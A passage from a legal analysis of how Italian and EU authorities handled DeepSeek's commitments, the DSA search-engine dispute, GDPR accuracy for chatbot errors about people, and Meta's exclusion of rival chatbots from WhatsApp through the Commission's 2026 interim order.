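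The AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches only if the user turns the function on and the question calls for it. To show this, its officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google listed results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek could also explain Pythagoras' theorem without looking anything up.

The experiment proves less than the AGCM wanted, because a service can be a search engine for some questions and not for others. The AGCM's legal argument is stronger. Under the DSA, a search engine must be an intermediary service, and AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek merely transmits, temporarily stores or hosts content for others. Under the recital, AI systems only "may" be intermediary services. The AGCM also pointed out that the DSA does not affect consumer law, and invoked its exclusive power over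 unfair practices under Article 27(1-bis).

AGCOM kept to its position on 25 March 2026, using almost the same wording about Nova, which it described as a system that searches the web and merges the results into a single output. That description fits Nova poorly, because the app mainly passes questions to other companies' chatbots. AGCOM also proposed updating its cooperation agreement with the AGCM to cover digital services.

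If AGCOM were right about the DSA, the Garante might benefit, since it had hoped for AGCOM's help in blocking DeepSeek. Berlin's data protection authority had already tried to use the DSA against DeepSeek in June 2025, when it notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. According to Christakis and Raj, both companies kept the app in their German stores.

### Can DeepSeek obey both authorities?

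The commitments in the AGCM's decision assume that people in Italy will sign up for DeepSeek and use it. DeepSeek cannot let them do so without processing their data, which the Garante had ordered it to stop doing. The AGCM's decision mentions neither the Garante nor the order. It records that DeepSeek "voluntarily" removed its app from the Italian stores after 29 January 2025, but omits that the Garante had begun asking questions on 28 January.

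Under the sign-up text that the AGCM made binding, new users accept DeepSeek's terms of use and privacy policy by registering. The Garante had found an earlier version of that privacy policy unlawful, partly because it was only in English. The commitments require DeepSeek to translate the terms of use but not the privacy policy. An Italian user could therefore be warned in Italian that the chatbot makes mistakes but still have to read in English how DeepSeek handles their conversations.

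DeepSeek also promised to show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian IP address. It could use the same technique to block most visitors from Italy, which the Garante's order seems to require.

The two measures are legally compatible. The AGCM cannot lift an order of the Garante, and the AGCM commitments do not give DeepSeek a legal basis for using anyone's data. The commitments are best understood as conditions that apply for as long as DeepSeek serves Italian consumers. DeepSeek could obey both authorities by closing its service to people in Italy, but the commitments would then protect almost nobody, because the Italian warnings would appear only to Italian speakers elsewhere, such as in Switzerland. If DeepSeek corrected the violations and the Garante then lifted its order, both authorities would get what they wanted.

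DeepSeek seems to have done what the AGCM asked but continued serving Italians despite the Garante's order to stop. The AGCM asked only for a few sentences, a translation and technical work that was partly under way. Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's readier cooperation in South Korea partly to the authority's greater leverage, but the AGCM had little leverage over a company with no base or advertising in Italy. The ease of complying probably explains the AGCM's success better.

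The AGCM's case may still help the Garante, because a company that hires Italian lawyers, translates its terms and shows them to Italian visitors can hardly claim that it does not offer its service in Italy.

By December 2025, the Telepass judgment and the 2025 protocol both gave the AGCM reason to contact the Garante. The AGCM could argue that a case about wrong answers did not concern personal data, but that is harder to defend for a sign-up page where users accept a privacy policy. The two authorities may have talked informally, but the commitments contain no sign of it, although an Italian privacy policy would have been easy to add.

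### False statements about people

A hallucination can also break data protection law, because the GDPR's accuracy principle (Article 5(1)(d)) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The principle protects the person the data describe, who may never have used the chatbot.

If DeepSeek gives a patient the false answer that a named surgeon lost her licence for malpractice, the AGCM's warning may lead the patient to check, which is the purpose of consumer law. But the warning does not correct the statement, and the surgeon needs DeepSeek to stop producing it. An error about Pythagoras' theorem may also mislead a consumer, but it involves no personal data.

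The Garante enforced the accuracy principle in October 2025, when it fined a company that supplied telemarketing contact lists €5,000 for several violations, including the use of inaccurate and outdated data, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a list, because the model generates each answer from patterns it learned in training and has no single entry to change. It may repeat the false claim when someone words the question differently. The company that runs the model can filter answers about a particular person, but this may also suppress true statements about that person or about someone else with the same name.

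Inaccurate output was one of the Garante's reasons for banning ChatGPT in 2023, as Christakis and Raj recall, but the Garante did not list a violation of the accuracy principle in its DeepSeek order. Better models might make fewer false statements about people, but DeepSeek's commitments to the AGCM give the surgeon no way to report an error and set no deadline for DeepSeek to deal with it. She could rely on the rights to correction and erasure that DeepSeek now lists in its privacy policy, and complain to the Garante if the company ignored her. The Garante would then have to decide whether to order a correction from a company it has already told to stop processing data about people in Italy.

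## Meta AI in WhatsApp: from the Italian investigation to the European Commission

In March 2025 Meta began adding its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. Seven months later it barred rival general-purpose chatbots from the app. The AGCM investigated both decisions in a single case, A576, as possible abuses of dominance, but each abuse would have to be proved differently.

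### Adding Meta AI to everyone's WhatsApp

Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it, placing a coloured circle on the main screen and the prompt "ask Meta AI" in the search bar. In its decision of 22 July 2025 opening the case, the AGCM noted that users could remove neither. They could add ChatGPT as a contact and chat with it in WhatsApp, but Meta AI remained more prominent.

The AGCM suspected tying, in which a dominant company uses its hold over one product to push another. The leading judgment is *Microsoft* (T-201/04), which the EU's General Court decided in 2007 and which concerned the media player that came with Windows. An authority has to show that:

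- the two products are separate;
- the company is dominant in the market for the first;
- customers cannot get the first without the second;
- the practice shuts out competition in the market for the second.

The company can still escape by proving an objective justification.

The first three points seem fairly easy to establish here. WhatsApp carries messages while Meta AI answers questions, and Meta also offers the chatbot on a separate website. About 90% of Italians use WhatsApp every month, and none of them could have the app without the Meta AI icon.

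The fourth is harder to show, because people can ignore the Meta AI icon. The AGCM argued that Meta had turned millions of WhatsApp users into potential Meta AI users almost instantly, without having to win them over. It added that Meta AI stores what users tell it, so its answers become more useful the more they use it, which gives them a reason not to switch.

Figures from later in the case suggest a modest effect so far. In November 2025, between 500,000 and one million people in Italy used Meta AI on WhatsApp each day, at most about 2% of the app's monthly users there. Meta said use was falling. But ChatGPT, by far the better-known chatbot, had only 50,000 to 500,000 daily users in Italy through its WhatsApp number. The AGCM never reached a final decision on tying.

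### The terms of 15 October 2025

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through a software interface, the WhatsApp Business API. On 15 October 2025 Meta added a clause to the API's contract that bars AI providers from the interface if AI is the main service they offer through it. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" which providers this covers. A restaurant can still use a chatbot to take orders, but OpenAI cannot offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

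The ban applied immediately to chatbots new to WhatsApp. Those already on it, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and the Spanish assistant Luzia, had until 15 January 2026 to leave. On 25 November 2025 the AGCM extended the case to the new terms, which it treated as a refusal of access.

Traditionally, a dominant company has to share its infrastructure only if rivals cannot do without it. In *Android Auto* (C-233/23), decided in February 2025 and arising from an AGCM case against Google, the Court of Justice relaxed this test for digital platforms that a company has built for others to use as well as itself. Refusing access to such a platform can be abusive even if access would only make the rival's product more attractive. The lower threshold is important here because ChatGPT became the world's most popular chatbot before it was on WhatsApp, which suggests that rivals can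 do without WhatsApp.

Meta had built the interface for others, and for a time it encouraged chatbot developers to use it. It had been promoting conversations with AI on WhatsApp since 2022. Meta charged for these conversations at first, and Luzia's Spanish developer, Factoria Elcano, told the AGCM that its monthly payments grew from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year. In November 2024 Meta made such messages free.

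### The interim measures

The AGCM held a hearing on 16 December and issued its order on 22 December 2025, less than four weeks after opening the interim proceedings and after only a summary examination of the case.

The AGCM defined two markets, one for consumer communication apps and one for chatbots and AI assistants. Both cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It left text messages and email out of the first market because messaging apps do more and do not charge per message. It also left out Apple's iMessage, which works only between Apple users. It said that including these services would not have changed the result.

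WhatsApp had 40–50% of users in the first market and Meta's other app, Messenger, had 20–30%. Snapchat and Telegram had 10–20% each. These shares are rough estimates, because the AGCM had only worldwide user numbers for the apps other than WhatsApp and assumed that each had the same proportion of its users in the EU as WhatsApp did. The finding of dominance also relies on two other facts: more than 80% of Italy's population uses WhatsApp, and people are reluctant to leave a messaging app that all their contacts use.

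The AGCM was most concerned about new companies with no large platform of their own. Elcano launched Luzia on messaging apps in April 2023 and added a separate app only in January 2024. When it tried to move its WhatsApp users to that app, the number of monthly users fell by 50–60%. This time, it expected at most half of its WhatsApp users to follow it off the platform, and in the worst case almost none. Poke, an assistant from the Californian start-up Interaction, works only inside messaging apps.

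OpenAI had less to lose, but it told the AGCM that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp were new to ChatGPT. Very few of them moved to OpenAI's own app when the company encouraged them to. These figures come from companies that wanted the order, and the AGCM had little time to test them. Luzia's failed migration is the strongest evidence among them because it happened before the dispute.

The AGCM also expected the damage to grow while it investigated. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that people could easily switch apps if a chatbot was not personalised, but that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations would start to set it apart. If Meta AI were the only chatbot on WhatsApp for a year or more, a final decision might come too late for rivals to win back its users.

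The order required Meta to suspend the October terms immediately, as far as they had effects in Italy, and to report on compliance within 15 days. The AGCM could impose a penalty of up to 5% of the group's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, or about €21 million a day based on 2024 turnover. In November the AGCM had also proposed to stop Meta from making Meta AI more prominent in WhatsApp, but it dropped that measure from the order and left the question to the main case.

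Meta reportedly complied by exempting users with Italian phone numbers from the ban, and in February 2026 began charging chatbot providers for messages to those users. The AGCM's order had suspended the October terms but did not set a price for access.

### Did chatbots strain WhatsApp?

Meta's main technical argument was that it had built the interface for businesses to reach their customers and had not planned for general-purpose chatbots. It said these chatbots caused interruptions even at low levels of use and undermined the business model behind its investment, and it expected both problems to get worse.

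The AGCM answered that Meta had produced no real evidence that hosting the chatbots was technically impossible. WhatsApp was still carrying conversations with Meta AI and with thousands of companies' customer-service systems. It added that any real difficulty called for a proportionate solution. OpenAI had offered to contribute staff and money. According to OpenAI, Meta replied that the issue was strategic priorities.

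The AGCM also calculated that rival chatbots sent less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion messages exchanged on WhatsApp every day. A comparison with traffic on the business interface would have been more useful, because Meta's complaint was about that interface and most of the 150 billion messages pass between friends and relatives who never use it. Still, Meta had to prove its justification, and a total ban that exempts its own chatbot is hard to justify as a way of saving capacity.

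Meta also argued that WhatsApp hardly matters to chatbots. Google can promote Gemini on Android phones, ChatGPT has an agreement with Apple, and the ban affected fewer than ten of some 600,000 business accounts in the EU that use the interface. This argument is fair for Google and, to some extent, OpenAI, but it applies much less to Luzia or Poke. Meta itself also chose WhatsApp as a main channel for Meta AI, and more than half of the questions Italians asked the assistant came through it.

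### How the case moved to Brussels

The European Commission opened its own investigation in early December 2025, after the AGCM had extended its case but before it issued its order. GDN Online reported that the Commission was acting on complaints from the French start-up Agentik, a Spanish rival and Poke's developer. The Commission's case covered the EEA except Italy.

The Commission excluded Italy because of Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003. Under that article, once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities can no longer apply Article 102 to the same conduct. The Commission must first consult any national authority already working on the case, but does not need its consent. If the Commission had included Italy in December, the AGCM could not have issued its order.

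The Commission had also excluded Italy from its 2020 investigation into how Amazon chose which sellers to feature, while the AGCM was pursuing a similar case. Amazon objected to facing two investigations, but the EU courts held that it could not challenge the exclusion.

The split left Meta with two authorities examining the same contract clause, in markets that the AGCM itself considered European. It also meant that rivals kept their access in Italy in January 2026 but lost it in the rest of the EEA.

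The Commission sent Meta its first formal objections in February. On 4 March Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. This did not satisfy the Commission, which announced on 15 April that it intended to impose interim measures (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Faces Risk of EU Restrictions Over WhatsApp AI Concern*, 2026). In April it also extended its case to Italy, which ended the AGCM's competence over the October terms. The closure of the AGCM's case was reported on 8 June, a day before the Commission's order.

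The fate of the tying complaint is less clear. Article 11(6) removes a national authority's competence only for the conduct the Commission is investigating. The Commission's announcement of its order describes a case about rivals' access to WhatsApp and does not mention the preinstallation of Meta AI, though it refers to "all parts of the case" without listing them. If preinstallation is not among them, the AGCM gave up a complaint it could legally have kept.

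### The Commission's order of 9 June 2026

The order requires Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Meta had five working days to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). If it disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, as well as daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. According to PPC Land, the Commission has used this power only once before under Regulation 1/2003, in a 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom.

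Meta's fee is the most contestable part. The Commission considered it equivalent in practice to the old ban. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta replied that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

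Meta has a point that a fee is not necessarily a ban, because Luzia grew on WhatsApp while paying for its messages. Whether a fee amounts to a ban depends on how high it is. But the Commission would have needed time to work out a fair price, and restoring the earlier terms was quicker. That makes free access easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

Meta said it would appeal. An appeal to the General Court does not automatically suspend an order, so Meta would have to request a suspension separately. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a commentary by the American law firm Steptoe, notes that in 2001 the EU courts suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months, because they had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew those measures.

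Steptoe also expects the final decision to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rivals. If the Commission has to prove this, it could well lose, because so many people use ChatGPT and Gemini without WhatsApp. Under *Android Auto*, however, it probably does not have to meet that standard.

The Commission published the full text of its order on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban, and that the fee restored meaningful access. The main investigation has no deadline.

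### The data protection side

The AGCM's opening decision also raised questions about personal data. The AGCM could not tell whether Meta trained its model on what WhatsApp users typed to Meta AI. Meta told users in a notice in the first chat that it did not. But its terms led, after several clicks, to a form for objecting to that use. Its privacy pages also said that Meta used people's interactions with AI for training, but used their private messages only if someone in the chat shared them with the chatbot. Meta also advised people not to tell Meta AI anything they did not want it to keep.

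In December Meta told the AGCM that "at the moment" it did not train its model on WhatsApp users' interactions in Italy. The AGCM still counted exclusive access to training data among the harms it feared. It quoted a page on which Meta said it used interactions with its AI on the basis of "legitimate interests". Under the GDPR, a company relying on this basis does not need consent, but people can object.

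The AGCM's complaint that Meta had imposed Meta AI on users was about their choice of product, and the AGCM treated their data as a competitive advantage that rivals could not match. It did not claim that Meta's conduct breached the GDPR. Data protection authorities were responsible for deciding whether Meta had a legal basis for using the data.

Because Meta's main EU establishment is in Ireland, the Irish authority leads on its GDPR cases under the one-stop-shop rule. In June 2024, at that authority's request, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In April 2025 the Garante told Italians how to object to the training. People without a Meta account whose details might appear in other users' posts could object too. In May, after Meta had improved its notices and objection form, the Irish authority let the training go ahead without formally approving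 it and asked for a report on how the safeguards worked. These steps dealt with training and did not settle whether people should be able to remove Meta AI from WhatsApp.

None of the AGCM's three decisions in the case mentions consulting the Garante or the Irish authority. Under *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) the AGCM may not have had to, because it was not assessing compliance with the GDPR. The broader Italian duty to consult, from the Telepass case, would be harder to avoid, since the AGCM relied on Meta's use of people's conversations as part of the harm. But a failure to consult makes a final decision unlawful, and the AGCM never took one. The AGCM had signed its protocol with the Garante in the same month as it opened the case. A case about a chatbot that learns from private conversations would have been a good first use of the protocol.

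### What access for rivals means for users' data

The return of rival assistants to WhatsApp gives people a real choice between companies with different data practices, although few are likely to compare privacy policies before asking a question. Luzia's users can also keep an assistant that remembers their conversations. Elcano said it could not transfer that memory to another channel.

The order does not change what Meta may do with the data it already has, nor does it require Meta to delete anything, stop training its model or seek consent. Someone who asks Meta AI about a medical test and later switches to ChatGPT has shared data with both Meta and OpenAI, and has to deal with each company separately to limit its use. More chatbots on WhatsApp may also mean that more companies collect sensitive information, and each needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

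An option to remove Meta AI would give users more control. It would directly address the complaint that Meta tied the assistant to WhatsApp, and users who removed it would no longer send it questions by accident through the search bar. Neither the AGCM nor the Commission has ordered Meta to offer this option.

Competition remedies could also have harmed privacy. An authority that regards Meta's exclusive training data as the problem could order Meta to share the data with rivals. This would help Luzia, but it would give people's conversations to companies they had never dealt with, and the authority would have to settle the GDPR questions first. Both interim orders avoided this difficulty by opening WhatsApp to rivals without requiring Meta to share data.

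The AGCM could still act on the contradictory notices under the Consumer Code, because Article 11(6) took away only its competition case. A company that tells users in one place that it does not train on their chats, and in another that it does, may well be misleading them.
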